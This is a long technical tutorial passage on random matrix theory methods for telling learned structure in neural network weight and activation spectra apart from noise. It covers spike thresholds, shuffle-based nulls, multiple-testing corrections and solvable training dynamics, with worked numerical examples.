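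Uniform random weights give the same band as normally distributed ones, because the law behaves like a law of large numbers for eigenvalues, as *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) puts it. The weights do have to be independent of each other. Some networks start from orthogonal matrices, whose rows are exactly perpendicular, so their weights are not independent and their eigenvalues are all equal at step 0.

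The upper edge is sharp only in the limit. *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) points out that in a finite matrix some eigenvalues are expected beyond it even when there is no signal, and that the edge also blurs when the entries have fat tails (unusually many extreme values). The Tracy–Widom distribution describes how the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix fluctuates around the edge. For a 32 by 128 matrix with σ = 1, it gives approximately these values:

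- The largest eigenvalue averages 2.14.
- It exceeds the edge of 2.25 in about one matrix in seven.
- It exceeds 2.32 in about one matrix in twenty.

The second eigenvalue averages about 1.96, so a first-to-second ratio of 1.1 is normal for random weights of this shape. The path covariance of a random walk, by contrast, gives a ratio of 4. The largest eigenvalue varies less as the matrix grows, and making both dimensions eight times larger reduces its variation to about a quarter.

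### How strong a signal has to be

Now suppose training has added one real direction to the random weights. In the simplest model, the addition is a planted matrix of rank one, meaning a single input direction multiplied by a single pattern across the neurons. A weak planted signal doesn't move the first eigenvalue. An outlier appears only when the signal passes a critical strength, called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold after the three mathematicians who published it in 2005.

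Park and colleagues write the signal's squared strength as θ². It is the total squared response of the layer to a unit input along the planted direction. Random weights contribute rσ² to this total, as they do for any direction, and the planted matrix supplies the rest. An outlier appears only if

θ² > σ²(r + √r).

Above the threshold, the first eigenvalue and its eigenvector's overlap with the planted pattern are

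λ₁ = θ² [1 + σ² / (θ² − rσ²)]

overlap = 1 − rσ²λ₁ / θ⁴.

For the 32 by 128 layer, the threshold is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The table gives three signal strengths, and its last column is for the input-side eigenvector, which has a different formula. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011) covers both sides of a rectangular matrix.

| θ² | Planted part alone | First eigenvalue | Overlap, neuron side | Overlap, input side |
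|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 (no outlier) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.33 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 4.09 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

In the first row, the planted direction is in the weights and may well affect the output, but the first eigenvalue stays at the edge and its eigenvector carries no information about the signal. A missing outlier is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned nothing. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) give an extreme case in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, where a student network that learns to copy a teacher with random weights has a random-looking spectrum even if it copies the teacher perfectly.

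The second row has an outlier, but its direction is mostly noise. The input-side eigenvector, which an analyst might plot to show what the layer detects, has an overlap of only 0.24 with the planted direction. The input side does worse than the neuron side because the same weights have to determine 128 entries instead of 32. Park and colleagues report neuron-side overlaps for this model, so those overlaps don't measure how accurately an input direction was recovered.

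The third row shows a clear detection. The first eigenvalue, 4.09, is still larger than the planted signal of 2.75 because noise adds to it. The second eigenvalue remains near the top of the bulk, so the first is only about 1.9 times as large. That ratio looks modest on a plot but would be extremely unusual in a random matrix of this shape.

Papers define signal strength differently. *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (Wang, Wu and Fan, 2024) counts only the planted part, and its threshold for the squared strength is √r when σ = 1. For the example layer, this threshold is 0.5, while Park and colleagues' is 0.75. The two agree once the rσ² from the random weights is added to the first, and both versions give the same eigenvalue and neuron-side overlap.

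All of these formulas describe the limit of large matrices. In Park and colleagues' simulations with 100 by 200 matrices, the largest eigenvalue followed the bulk edge below the threshold and the formula for λ₁ above it. As they increased N from 128 to 1,024, the overlap approached the predicted curve and varied less between random draws. A 32 by 128 layer is smaller than any of these matrices. For θ² = 1, the formula predicts an eigenvalue of 2.33, which about one random matrix in twenty exceeds, so a single layer with this signal would often be mistaken for noise.

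Training can strengthen the planted part while shrinking the random part, so a direction may cross the threshold late in training even if the planted part is growing slowly.

### Sampling noise in activations

An activation covariance has a second source of randomness, because the analyst estimates it from a finite set of inputs. If 64 units vary independently, each with variance 1, the true covariance matrix is the identity and all its eigenvalues are 1. When the analyst estimates it from 128 inputs, the same law applies, with the ratio of units to inputs, 64/128 = 0.5, in place of r. The estimated eigenvalues spread from (1 − √0.5)² ≈ 0.09 to (1 + √0.5)² ≈ 2.9. The largest is about 34 times the smallest, entirely because of sampling.

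More probe inputs narrow the band. For the same 64 units, 6,400 inputs reduce it to between 0.81 and 1.21. A layer of 512 neurons measured on 10,000 inputs still has a band from about 0.6 to 1.5. With more units than inputs, the estimate misses some directions entirely, so 512 neurons measured on 128 inputs give at least 384 eigenvalues of zero. *Graph-Based Representation Learning of Neuronal Dynamics and Behavior* (2024), which applies the law to recordings with more neurons than time points, warns that the covariance of such recordings is unreliable for further analysis.

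Activation covariance also has a threshold, which Zhang and Wang (2026) give in *Spectrum Is Not Enough* for a population with variance 1 + β in one direction and 1 in every other. The sample has an outlying eigenvalue only if β exceeds the square root of the ratio of units to inputs. With 64 units and 128 inputs, the special direction needs a variance above 1.71. With 6,400 inputs, it needs a variance above 1.1. Activations have an advantage over weights here, because the analyst can collect more inputs but cannot change the shape of a weight matrix.

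These numbers apply to independent inputs. Neighbouring positions in an image, or successive words in a text, resemble each other, so ten thousand of them contain less information than ten thousand independent inputs. The true band is therefore wider than the formula gives.

### Building a comparison for a small matrix

For small layers, estimating the effect of chance by simulation is safer than relying on a limit law. The analyst generates many matrices that resemble the layer but have no learned structure, then checks where the observed gap falls among the gaps in those matrices. Statisticians call such a comparison a null, and four nulls that test different things are useful here.

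| Null | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| The layer at step 0 | Shape, initialization scheme, this run's random draw | Everything training did, including changes of scale |
| Redrawn random matrices | Shape, overall variance | The distribution of weight sizes and all structure |
| All entries shuffled | Shape and the value of every entry | Which neuron and input each weight belongs to |
| Entries shuffled within each column | The set of values in each column | How the columns line up with one another |

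The layer's weights at step 0 are the most direct control, and they are valid even for unusual initialization schemes. But they are a single random draw, which can have an unusually large or small eigenvalue gap. Redrawing the initial weights a few hundred times gives a distribution to compare against. Because training often changes the overall size of the weights, the analyst should compare eigenvalue ratios or shares of the trace instead of raw eigenvalues.

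Thamm and colleagues used the step 0 comparison on an image classifier with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. After training, most singular values of the second hidden layer's weights still followed a Marchenko–Pastur curve close to the original one, but a few larger singular values had appeared. For the trained layer, they set the curve's lower edge at the smallest observed singular value and fitted the upper edge and the variance to the data, so the curve describes the bulk more than it predicts it.

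They also tested whether the entries of each eigenvector look like independent draws from a bell curve, as they do in a random matrix. A standard test found no departure from this for most eigenvectors of WᵀW, but clear departures for those with the largest singular values. This test can help when an eigenvalue is borderline, but it can miss a learned direction whose entries also look like draws from a bell curve. Park and colleagues drew their planted directions from a bell curve, so the test would classify them as random even if the network had learned them perfectly.

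Shuffling all entries means writing the matrix as one long list, permuting it at random and cutting it back into rows. It requires no assumption about how the weights are distributed. The weight matrix of the two-neuron network from the first section has entries 3, 3, 1 and −1, which can be arranged in a two by two matrix in twelve ways. Eight of these arrangements give the original eigenvalues, 18 and 2, and the other four give 10 and 10. Since most arrangements produce a ratio of 9, that ratio is not evidence of structure in a matrix this small.

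Shuffling within columns tests only whether the way the columns line up affects the eigenvalues. For the same two neurons, it permutes the two weights on the first input, which are both 3, and the two on the second, which are 1 and −1. The eigenvalues are 18 and 2 every time, so the whole gap comes from the first input's larger weights. For activations, each column is one unit, and the shuffle permutes its values across the probe inputs. This keeps each unit's variance but removes any tendency of units to vary together.

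The column version is known in statistics as parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes it as an algorithm that, by default, makes 19 shuffled copies and compares the data's first singular value with the largest first singular value among the copies. If the data's value is larger, the algorithm moves on to the second singular value, and it stops at the first one that fails. Nineteen copies are enough for a test at the 5% level, because if the data were no different from the copies, the data's first singular value would be the largest of the twenty one time in twenty. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) shows theoretically that in certain large factor models, permuting destroys the signal but leaves the noise as it was, so the method reliably finds large components.

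### When a shuffle gives the wrong answer

Shuffling moves a very large weight but doesn't shrink it. In the 32 by 128 layer, where a typical weight is about 0.09, a single weight of 3 contributes a squared strength of 9 wherever it lands, so every shuffled copy has a first eigenvalue of about 10. The trained layer's first eigenvalue is about the same, so the test finds nothing unusual. That result is correct for the outlier, whose effect doesn't depend on how the weights are arranged, but the test also misses any real shared direction with a smaller eigenvalue.

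According to the threshold formula, a single weight produces its own outlier eigenvalue when it exceeds the typical weight by a factor of (ND)^¼, the fourth root of the number of entries. This factor is 8 for the 32 by 128 layer and about 23 for a 512 by 512 layer.

*SETOL* (2025), a theory of layer spectra, calls outliers that remain after a shuffle "correlation traps" and links them to unusually large elements or an unusually large average element. Shuffling preserves both. If all the weights in the example layer shift up by 0.02, about a quarter of their typical size, every shuffled copy has an outlier, because the shift is small for each weight but the same for all 4,096. An average above one eighth of the typical weight is enough to produce an outlier, whereas a single weight must exceed eight times the typical weight.

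Such outliers may be worth studying. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) argues that ordinary training can make a few weights abnormally large, and treats an outlier that survives shuffling as the sign of an atypical layer. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) counts an eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix as a trap only if it exceeds the bulk edge by a Tracy–Widom margin, and reports that test accuracy in long grokking runs fell as the number of traps rose. So if a layer's shuffled copies have outliers, its largest entries need to be inspected before any conclusion about directions. A simple check is to set aside the few largest weights and repeat the shuffle.

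A strong first direction can also cause the shuffling test to miss a second one. Suppose the example layer contains two planted directions, with squared strengths 32 and 2.75. The weaker one produces an eigenvalue of about 4.1, well above the true bulk edge of 2.25. But the strong direction roughly doubles the total squared weight, and shuffling spreads that total across the matrix, which raises the edge of the shuffled bulk to about 4.7. The weaker direction therefore fails the test, although it would have passed if it were the only one planted.

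*Deterministic parallel analysis* calls this shadowing and addresses it by subtracting each component after it passes, then recomputing the null from what remains. In the example, this lowers the edge to about 2.4, and the second direction passes. This may not always be enough, because *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that existing versions of parallel analysis, including this one, are still sensitive to very large signals. Using ratios of successive eigenvalues also reduces the problem, because a ratio doesn't depend on the overall scale.

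### Testing every position, layer and checkpoint

Because λ₁/λ₂ misses a pair of equally dominant directions, the analyst should test the ratio at every position, for instance like this:

```
λ = eigenvalues of the trained layer, largest first
ratio[k] = λ[k] / λ[k+1]        for each position k

repeat 999 times:
    R = null matrix of the same shape
    record the same ratios for R

p[k] = (1 + number of null ratios at k that
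            are at least ratio[k]) / 1000
```

p[k] estimates how often the null produces a gap at least as large at position k. Comparing gaps at the same position matters most near the bottom of the spectrum, where the eigenvalues of a random square matrix are close to zero, so the ratios between them are often large by chance. When the first eigenvalue is an outlier, though, the second is the top of the remaining bulk and behaves like the first eigenvalue of a random matrix, so it is safer to compare λ₂/λ₃ with the null's λ₁/λ₂.

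For a 32 by 128 layer, a thousand decompositions take about a second, so computing time is no reason to use only a few null matrices.

Testing many layers and checkpoints makes false alarms likely. Four layers at 100 checkpoints give 400 tests of the first ratio alone, and at the 5% level about 20 of them will pass in a network that has learned nothing. These false alarms tend to occur at consecutive checkpoints because the weights change little from one to the next, so a gap that lasts for ten checkpoints is much weaker evidence than ten separate gaps.

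One correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. For 400 tests, each p-value must be below 0.000125, which takes at least 8,000 null matrices to establish. In the example layer, the first eigenvalue would have to exceed roughly 2.6 instead of 2.32. The planted signal with θ² = 3 still passes easily, and the one with θ² = 1 usually doesn't. This correction is somewhat too strict when the tests overlap as much as neighbouring checkpoints do. If the network is quick to train, a better correction is to train it several times on data with shuffled labels, find the largest gap anywhere in each run, and compare the real run's largest gap with those. Shuffled labels give a different null, because a network trained on them can still memorize its examples and pick up structure in the inputs. The comparison isolates the part of the gap that depends on the real relation between inputs and labels.

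The same caution applies to choices made after seeing the data. If an analyst tries centred and uncentred matrices, weights and activations, and the ratio and the share, then reports whichever shows the clearest gap, they have run several tests and should count them all.

### When the bulk itself is not random

So far, we have treated the eigenvalues below the outlier as noise of a known shape. This was a fair approximation for the weights of Thamm and colleagues' classifiers, but Zhang and Wang found in October 2026 that it can fail badly for activations on real data.

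The first test used synthetic data that satisfied the theory's assumptions, with 4,096 samples in 784 dimensions and one planted direction of adjustable strength s. The data had variance 1 in the planted direction and 1 − s² in every other direction. The theory predicts that the first eigenvalue separates from the bulk above s = 0.551. In the test, it visibly separated between s = 0.6 and s = 0.7, slightly above the threshold, as one would expect from a finite sample and a detection rule that requires a margin. The second eigenvalue matched the theoretical bulk edge to within 1%.

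Zhang and Wang then computed the same statistics on real activations. They trained one small network on each of five image datasets, for three passes over 20,000 images, and measured the covariance of the inputs to three layers on 4,096 fresh images, which gave fifteen spectra. If each spectrum were a random bulk with one outlier, the second eigenvalue would again lie at the edge of the bulk. Instead, it lay 5.3 to 73 times above the edge implied by the average of the bulk eigenvalues. Under a test based on that edge, the first and second eigenvalues would both be significant in all fifteen cases. Zhang and Wang conclude that the threshold cannot be used on such spectra because it has no valid null model for them.

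The ratios of the first eigenvalue to the second were smaller. After centring, they ranged from 1.13 to 25.5, and in every dataset the largest of the three layers' ratios came from the first layer's input, which is the image itself. The ratio of 25.5, from a set of pathology images, therefore describes the pixels and does not depend on training. In that network's two deeper layers the ratios were 22.3 and 9.9, and the images may also account for much of the gap between the first and second eigenvalues there.

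The misfit probably arises because real data has very unequal variances in different directions. The variance of natural images falls off gradually over many directions, so there is no flat background for a single direction to stand out from. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2009) proved that thresholds exist for a much wider class of random matrices, but the critical value depends on the whole shape of the bulk. In simulations by Zhang and Wang, a planted direction needed a strength of about 0.52 times the largest bulk variance to produce an outlier when the bulk was flat, and about 2.2 times when the bulk fell off as a power law.

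Wang and colleagues show that the activation covariance of a random, untrained network has a deformed bulk, whose shape depends on the spectrum of the inputs, and that outliers in the inputs can pass through the layers. They also note an earlier result that some activation functions create outliers when the input has none. ReLU can do this, although odd functions such as tanh don't. For example, a longer input vector raises ReLU's average activation across all neurons, so the activations vary together whenever the inputs vary in length. Subtracting the mean activations doesn't remove this variation.

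These results bear on *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026), which treats activation eigenvalues outside the Marchenko–Pastur bulk as "carriers of causal information" and compresses networks by projecting them onto the corresponding directions. The compressed networks reportedly keep their accuracy. That is useful, but it doesn't validate the bulk edge as a cut-off, because keeping the directions with the most variance is often a good way to compress activations wherever the cut-off is placed.

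Zhang and Wang trained only one small network per dataset, and only briefly, so the range from 5.3 to 73 may not be typical of other networks. They also didn't test weight matrices. But sampling is unlikely to explain a misfit this large, and the bulk-edge formula should not be used to decide whether a gap in real activations is significant.

Shuffling each unit's activations across inputs avoids the formula, but its null hypothesis is that the units are independent, which is false on real images even before training. Running the untrained network on the same probe inputs gives a more informative comparison. This preserves the data's uneven variances, the architecture and the sampling noise, and removes only what training added. Repeating it with a few hundred fresh initializations gives a distribution for the gap at each layer. If the trained network's gap lies well outside that distribution,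 training has changed the activations in a way that neither the data nor the architecture accounts for.

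## How training produces one large eigenvalue

Training adds many small corrections to a layer's random starting weights. The first eigenvalue separates from the bulk when enough of those corrections share a direction, or when the random part of the weights shrinks enough. The simplest network that learns a single direction can be solved exactly, and the solution gives the training step at which this eigenvalue separates.

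### A student that copies one direction

In the solvable model of Park and colleagues, a student network is trained to match a teacher network. Each is a single weight matrix without an activation function. The teacher is W* = uvᵀ, where v is a unit vector in the input space and u is a unit vector over the neurons, so its output depends only on the input's component along v. The student starts with independent random weights of variance σ²/D, and the input components are uncorrelated, each with variance 1.

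The student's error on an input x is half the squared length of (W* − W)x, and its gradient is −(W* − W)xxᵀ. Averaged over unlimited data, xxᵀ becomes the identity matrix and the gradient becomes −(W* − W). A gradient step of size ε therefore gives

W′ = (1 − ε)W + εW*.

Each step moves the student a fraction ε of the remaining distance to the teacher. After t steps,

W(t) = (1 − ε)ᵗ W(0) + [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] uvᵀ.

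The first term is the original random matrix, scaled down. Its variance is σₜ² = (1 − ε)²ᵗσ², so both edges of the bulk shrink by the factor (1 − ε)²ᵗ. The second term is a planted direction whose strength grows from 0 to 1. The layer's total squared response along v is

θₜ² = rσₜ² + [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ]².

Putting these two quantities into the threshold for an outlier gives the time at which one appears:

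t_c = ln(1 + r^¼ σ) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

For the 32 by 128 layer, with r = 0.25, σ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, this is 5.1 steps. The table shows how the layer changes during training, using the large-matrix formulas with σₜ and θₜ in place of σ and θ.

| Step | First eigenvalue | Bulk edge | Ratio | Overlap, neuron side | Overlap, input side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
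| 5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.04 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 2.1 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The first eigenvalue falls by three quarters while the dominant direction forms, reaching its lowest value, 0.58, at step 9 before climbing towards 1. The direction's growth shows in the ratios of the first eigenvalue to the bulk edge and to the second eigenvalue, which stays near that edge. Without these ratios, the early fall would look like the opposite of learning. The first eigenvalue's share of the trace also rises, from about 7% at the start to 14% at step 10 and 63% at step 20.

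In a layer this small, the outlier becomes detectable slightly later than 5.1 steps. Dividing the eigenvalues by 0.9²ᵗ puts them on the scale of the untrained layer, where the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2.32 in one random matrix in twenty. On that scale, the first eigenvalue is 2.35 at step 6, which is borderline, and 2.65 at step 7, which would typically be significant even after a correction for 400 tests.

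The step size and the scale σ of the starting weights both affect when the outlier appears. Halving the step size roughly doubles t_c, to 10.4 steps. Doubling σ instead raises t_c to 8.4 steps, because the signal has to outgrow larger random weights. With σ = 0.1, the outlier is present after the first step. As long as the step size is below 1, it doesn't affect whether the outlier appears, because this student can reduce its error to zero only by matching the teacher.

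The random part shrinks because the training data vary along every input direction, and the teacher's response is zero along all but one of them. With fewer training examples than input dimensions, some directions receive no gradient, and the random weights along them do not change. Park and colleagues also solved the first training step for a finite training set. With as many examples as input dimensions, an outlier appeared only for a limited range of step sizes, and at larger steps it merged back into the bulk. With ten times as many examples, the results were close to those for unlimited data.

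An outlier can also rise above the bulk without the bulk shrinking. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) trained image classifiers of several widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one early layer, the bulk did not move over thousands of training steps while a few singular values left it. The outliers followed similar paths in networks with 256 and 2,048 channels. In such a layer, the first eigenvalue grows as the direction forms, so its raw size can be informative, but only after a check that the bulk has not moved.

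### What one gradient step adds

An activation function changes the two coefficients in the update. For a teacher and student that both end in a ReLU, Park and colleagues find that the first step is approximately

W′ = (1 − ε/2)W + (ε/4)W*.

The ½ is the fraction of inputs on which a student neuron is active, since an inactive neuron receives no gradient. The ¼ is the fraction on which the corresponding teacher neuron is active too. The activation function therefore reduces the signal to a quarter, so a single step has to be larger to produce an outlier. For the example layer, the smallest step that does so rises from 0.41 without the activation function to 1.17 with it.

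In a network with a hidden layer, the teacher's weights no longer appear directly in the gradient, but the first step can still add something close to a single direction. Let the output be f(x) = Σ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x), where φ is the activation function, wᵢ holds the weights of neuron i and aᵢ is its output weight. For a target y, the gradient descent update to neuron i is proportional to the average of

(y − f(x)) aᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) x.

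At the start of training, wᵢ is random and almost unrelated to the target, so the slope φ′ can be replaced, to a first approximation, by its average c. The whole update to W is then

ηc abᵀ, with b = average of (y − f(x)) x,

where η is the step size and a lists the output weights. Every row of this update is a multiple of the same vector b, so the matrix has rank one. Its input direction is b, and its pattern across neurons is a. The variation in φ′ that the approximation ignores adds many further small components.

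If the step is large enough, abᵀ crosses the threshold and one aligned outlier appears. Jimmy Ba and co-workers proved this in 2022 for a single large step on the first layer, and much of the later theory of how networks learn features starts from their result.

The outlier aligns only with the part of the target that a straight-line fit would capture, which the vector b measures. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and y = x₁ + x₁x₂. If f starts near zero, b is the average of yx, which equals 1 for the first input and 0 for all the others. After one step, the dominant direction therefore contains only x₁, even though the target also depends on x₂. If y = x₁², b is zero because x₁³ averages to zero, and a first step of any size creates no aligned outlier.

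### The same network with three kinds of spectrum

A network can also learn its training data without producing an outlier. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained the same network in four ways from the same starting weights. The network had 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden neurons, and the 2,000 training examples had noisy labels from a teacher that depended mainly on one input direction.

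| Training method | Learning rate | Test error | Final spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all data | 5.0 | 0.36 | Unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.37 | Unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.24 | Bulk and one outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.21 | Heavy tail |

Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Adam is a variant that adapts the step size, or learning rate, separately for each weight. Wang and colleagues use learning rates as high as 22 because of how they scaled their network, so these values don't carry over to other code.

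For comparison, a model that keeps the network's initial features fixed and fits only a linear approximation around the starting weights had an error of 0.32. The two runs with unchanged spectra had higher error than this, and the two with changed spectra had lower error.

In experiments that varied only the learning rate and trained each network until its training error was below 10⁻⁵, the outlier eigenvalue appeared above a threshold learning rate. The overlap between the first input-side eigenvector and the teacher's direction rose at about the same learning rate.

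In the linear student, a small step size only delays the outlier. The wide network differs because it has many ways to fit its training data. With 1.5 million first-layer weights and 2,000 examples, a tiny change to every weight is enough to fit the data, and training stops before any single direction has grown. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for gradient descent on the first layer of sufficiently wide networks. The weights move a total distance of order √h, where h is the number of hidden neurons, while the initial weight vector has length of order h. The bulk therefore cannot change appreciably. The proof does not rule out a few outliers, so it does not by itself explain why none appeared.

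The run with Adam had the lowest error but no single dominant direction. Its spectrum had a heavy tail, meaning that many eigenvalues spread gradually beyond the original bulk. In a related experiment with five teacher directions, the first 100 eigenvectors of WᵀW came much closer to spanning those directions after training with Adam than after either form of gradient descent. An analyst who looked only at the first eigenvector of such a network would miss most of what it had learned.

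A heavy tail doesn't guarantee learning either. Wang and colleagues created one without training by drawing the initial weights from a distribution with extreme values. One of their trained networks also ended with a heavy tail but predicted worse than a constant guess.

They also tracked BERT, a pre-trained language model, while training it to classify the sentiment of tweets. They computed the matrix of inner products between the last hidden layer's activations for different examples, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to scale, as the uncentred activation matrix. The first eigenvalue fell and then rose, while its eigenvector became more closely aligned with the labels. BERT differs greatly from the linear student, and its first eigenvalue was already large before this training began, but in both models the first direction became more informative as its eigenvalue fell.

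### Directions that appear one after another

In the linear student, all teacher directions would approach their final strength at the same rate, but with two layers of weights, small starting values make them appear one after another.

Consider a two-layer network without activation functions and a single direction, along which the target requires strength s. If the first layer has weight w along this direction and the second has weight a, the network's strength is p = aw. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at rates

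dw/dt = a(s − p) and da/dt = w(s − p).

Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so when both are close to zero, both grow slowly. If they start equal, they remain equal, and

dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

While p is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s. From a starting value p₀, it reaches half its final value at time

ln(s/p₀ − 1) / (2s).

The network therefore learns stronger directions earlier. Since a = w, the eigenvalue of WᵀW along a direction is w² = p, so this order is visible in the spectrum. Take two directions with strengths 3 and 1, both starting from p₀ = 0.001. The first eigenvalue reaches half its final value at time 1.33 and the second at 3.45. At time 2 the eigenvalues are 2.95 and 0.05, a ratio of 57, but by the end of training they are 3 and 1.

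The ratio of 57 occurs at a stage of training when the network has learned one direction but not the next, so it is a poor guide to the solution. Smaller starting weights lengthen this stage. With p₀ = 0.000001, the halfway points are 2.49 and 6.91, so the interval between them roughly doubles. If both directions start at 0.5 instead, the ratio never exceeds about 3.5.

Directions can also appear in sequence because learning one makes another learnable. In the example y = x₁ + x₁x₂, the first step gave no information about x₂. But once the neurons have a large weight on x₁, the slope φ′ depends on x₁ and can no longer be replaced by its average. A ReLU neuron with a positive weight on x₁ is then active mainly when x₁ is positive. On those inputs, y increases with x₂, so the gradient starts to change the neuron's weight on x₂, and a second outlier can form along x₂.

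Some directions take much longer still. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) distinguish easy directions, which a two-layer network begins to learn within a few steps, from hard ones. For a typical target that stays the same when x₁ and x₂ are swapped, the sum x₁ + x₂ is easy and the difference x₁ − x₂ is hard. The swap reverses the sign of the difference but leaves the target and the sum unchanged, so the difference averages zero for any given values of the target and the sum. Montanari and Wang prove that, in the limit of many inputs, the network's weights remain almost perpendicular to the hard directions after any fixed number of steps.

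An outlier in a different matrix, the Hessian, starts the later learning. The Hessian holds the second derivatives of the training error and describes its curvature. After the easy directions have been learned, the gradient becomes small. If there are enough training examples per input, the Hessian then has an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector partly aligns with a hard direction. The error curves downwards along this eigenvector, so the weights gradually move that way. For one neuron learning a target of the form x₁², the theory predicts that this requires about 6 examples per input, which matches simulations. The result about the Hessian has been proven, but the step from there to the later learning rests on a heuristic argument and the simulations.

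This delay doesn't depend on small initial weights, and the weight spectrum doesn't show it in advance. The training error can also level off between stages, so a plateau is not a reliable sign that training has finished. A gap at a single checkpoint therefore shows which direction came first, but the network may eventually use more directions. The simplest check is to continue the run well past the first plateau, although this can't rule out a later stage.

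### From large weights to sensitivity

The output is not necessarily sensitive to a direction that training has strengthened in W. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that WᵀW becomes proportional to the average outer product of the network's input gradients. If so, the strongest directions in W are also the ones to which the output is most sensitive on average.

Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's N weighted sums. The gradient with respect to the layer's input is then Wᵀg, and the average outer product is

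WᵀKW, with K = average of ggᵀ.

K is an N by N matrix that measures how sensitive the output is to each pattern across the neurons. If K is a multiple of the identity, the output is equally sensitive to every pattern and the two matrices are exactly proportional. For other K, they can still have the same leading directions if the output is most sensitive to the patterns with large weights.

The subtracting two-neuron network violated the conjecture because its K gives no weight to the pattern (1, 1), which carries the dominant input direction.

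Training usually prevents such a mismatch because it builds W from the same vectors that make up K. For each example, the gradient step adds a multiple of gxᵀ to W. The patterns across neurons that grow are therefore those the output was sensitive to at the time of the update. In 2024 Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala similarly showed that the correlation between the two matrices amounts to an alignment between W's neuron-side singular vectors and the gradients g, and that gradient descent's weight changes drive this alignment.

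This account also explains why initial weights weaken the match. They are part of W, but no gradient put them there.

A linear network with one output shows how WᵀW can fail to match the average gradient outer product when the initial weights dominate. Let the output be aᵀWx and the target β·x. The network fits the target perfectly when Wᵀa = β, and its average gradient outer product is then ββᵀ, which has a single nonzero eigenvalue. If the output weights a are large, a tiny change to W achieves this. The spectrum of WᵀW remains that of a random matrix, so the one direction the network has learned can't be detected from it. The runs with unchanged spectra that Wang and colleagues describe seem to be in a similar regime.

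Starting from small weights gives a much better match, though still not proportionality. For a two-layer linear network with several outputs, f(x) = AWx, K becomes AᵀA when the outer products are added up over the outputs. The two layers grow together, just as a and w did in the previous example, so AᵀA stays close to WWᵀ. Substituting this gives

WᵀKW = WᵀWWᵀW = (WᵀW)².

If the conjecture holds, the gradient matrix WᵀKW has the same eigenvectors as WᵀW, but its eigenvalues are squared. For example, if WᵀW is diag(18, 2), the gradient matrix is diag(324, 4), and the ratio between its eigenvalues is 81 instead of 9. The first eigenvector of WᵀW then reliably gives the direction of greatest sensitivity, but the ratio between the eigenvalues of WᵀW understates how strongly the output depends on that direction relative to the others. Computing WᵀKW directly takes one gradient per probe input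 for each output, so in a small network there is little reason to rely on the conjecture when the answer matters.

### Outliers that do not follow the target

Large steps helped Wang and colleagues' network, but steps can be too large. In the linear student, a step size between 1 and 2 makes the weights overshoot the teacher and oscillate around it, although they still converge. Overly large steps did more harm in Park and colleagues' simulations with tanh and ReLU students. The first eigenvectors overlapped with the teacher's direction after one update, but most of that overlap was gone after 75 updates.

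They found a more misleading case when they trained a small ReLU network to predict age from photographs of faces, using many combinations of step size and initial variance. In the middle of the range, the test error was low and the leading input directions looked like facial features that differed from the first principal components of the photographs. With somewhat larger steps, training still converged, but to a worse solution whose leading directions closely matched those principal components.

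One explanation is that a network can acquire a dominant direction from its inputs without learning the task. Each photograph x changes the first-layer weights by a multiple of κxᵀ, where κ lists the error signals that reach the neurons. If the steps are so large that κ fluctuates with no stable relation to the labels, the updates average to nearly zero, but their squares do not. The input-side matrix of the accumulated updates is then proportional to the average of xxᵀ, so its first eigenvector is the direction in which the inputs have the largest mean square.

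Comparing runs does not expose this problem. When no teacher is available, Park and colleagues suggest training from several random starts and measuring whether the first eigenvectors agree. In the runs with overly large steps, the eigenvectors agreed because all the networks were trained on the same photographs. An analyst should therefore also compare the eigenvector with the first principal component of the inputs.

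Disagreement between runs is also hard to interpret. If each run's eigenvector has an overlap of 0.44 with the signal and the rest is independent noise, the eigenvectors of two runs have an overlap of only about 0.44² ≈ 0.19. At step 6 of the worked example, the input-side eigenvectors of two runs would have an overlap of about 0.07, which is low but still well above the 1/128 ≈ 0.008 expected from random directions.

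Stochastic gradient descent can produce an outlier eigenvalue outside the target's direction, even at an ordinary step size. In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan (2026) trained a ReLU network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons on a target that depended on a single input direction. They trained it for 2,000 steps, using one new example at each step. They then removed the target's direction from every neuron's weights, leaving only input directions that carried no information about the target, and computed the neuron-side matrix of what remained. The bulk edge of this matrix was at 4 before training. After training, its largest eigenvalue was 63.3, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over five runs.

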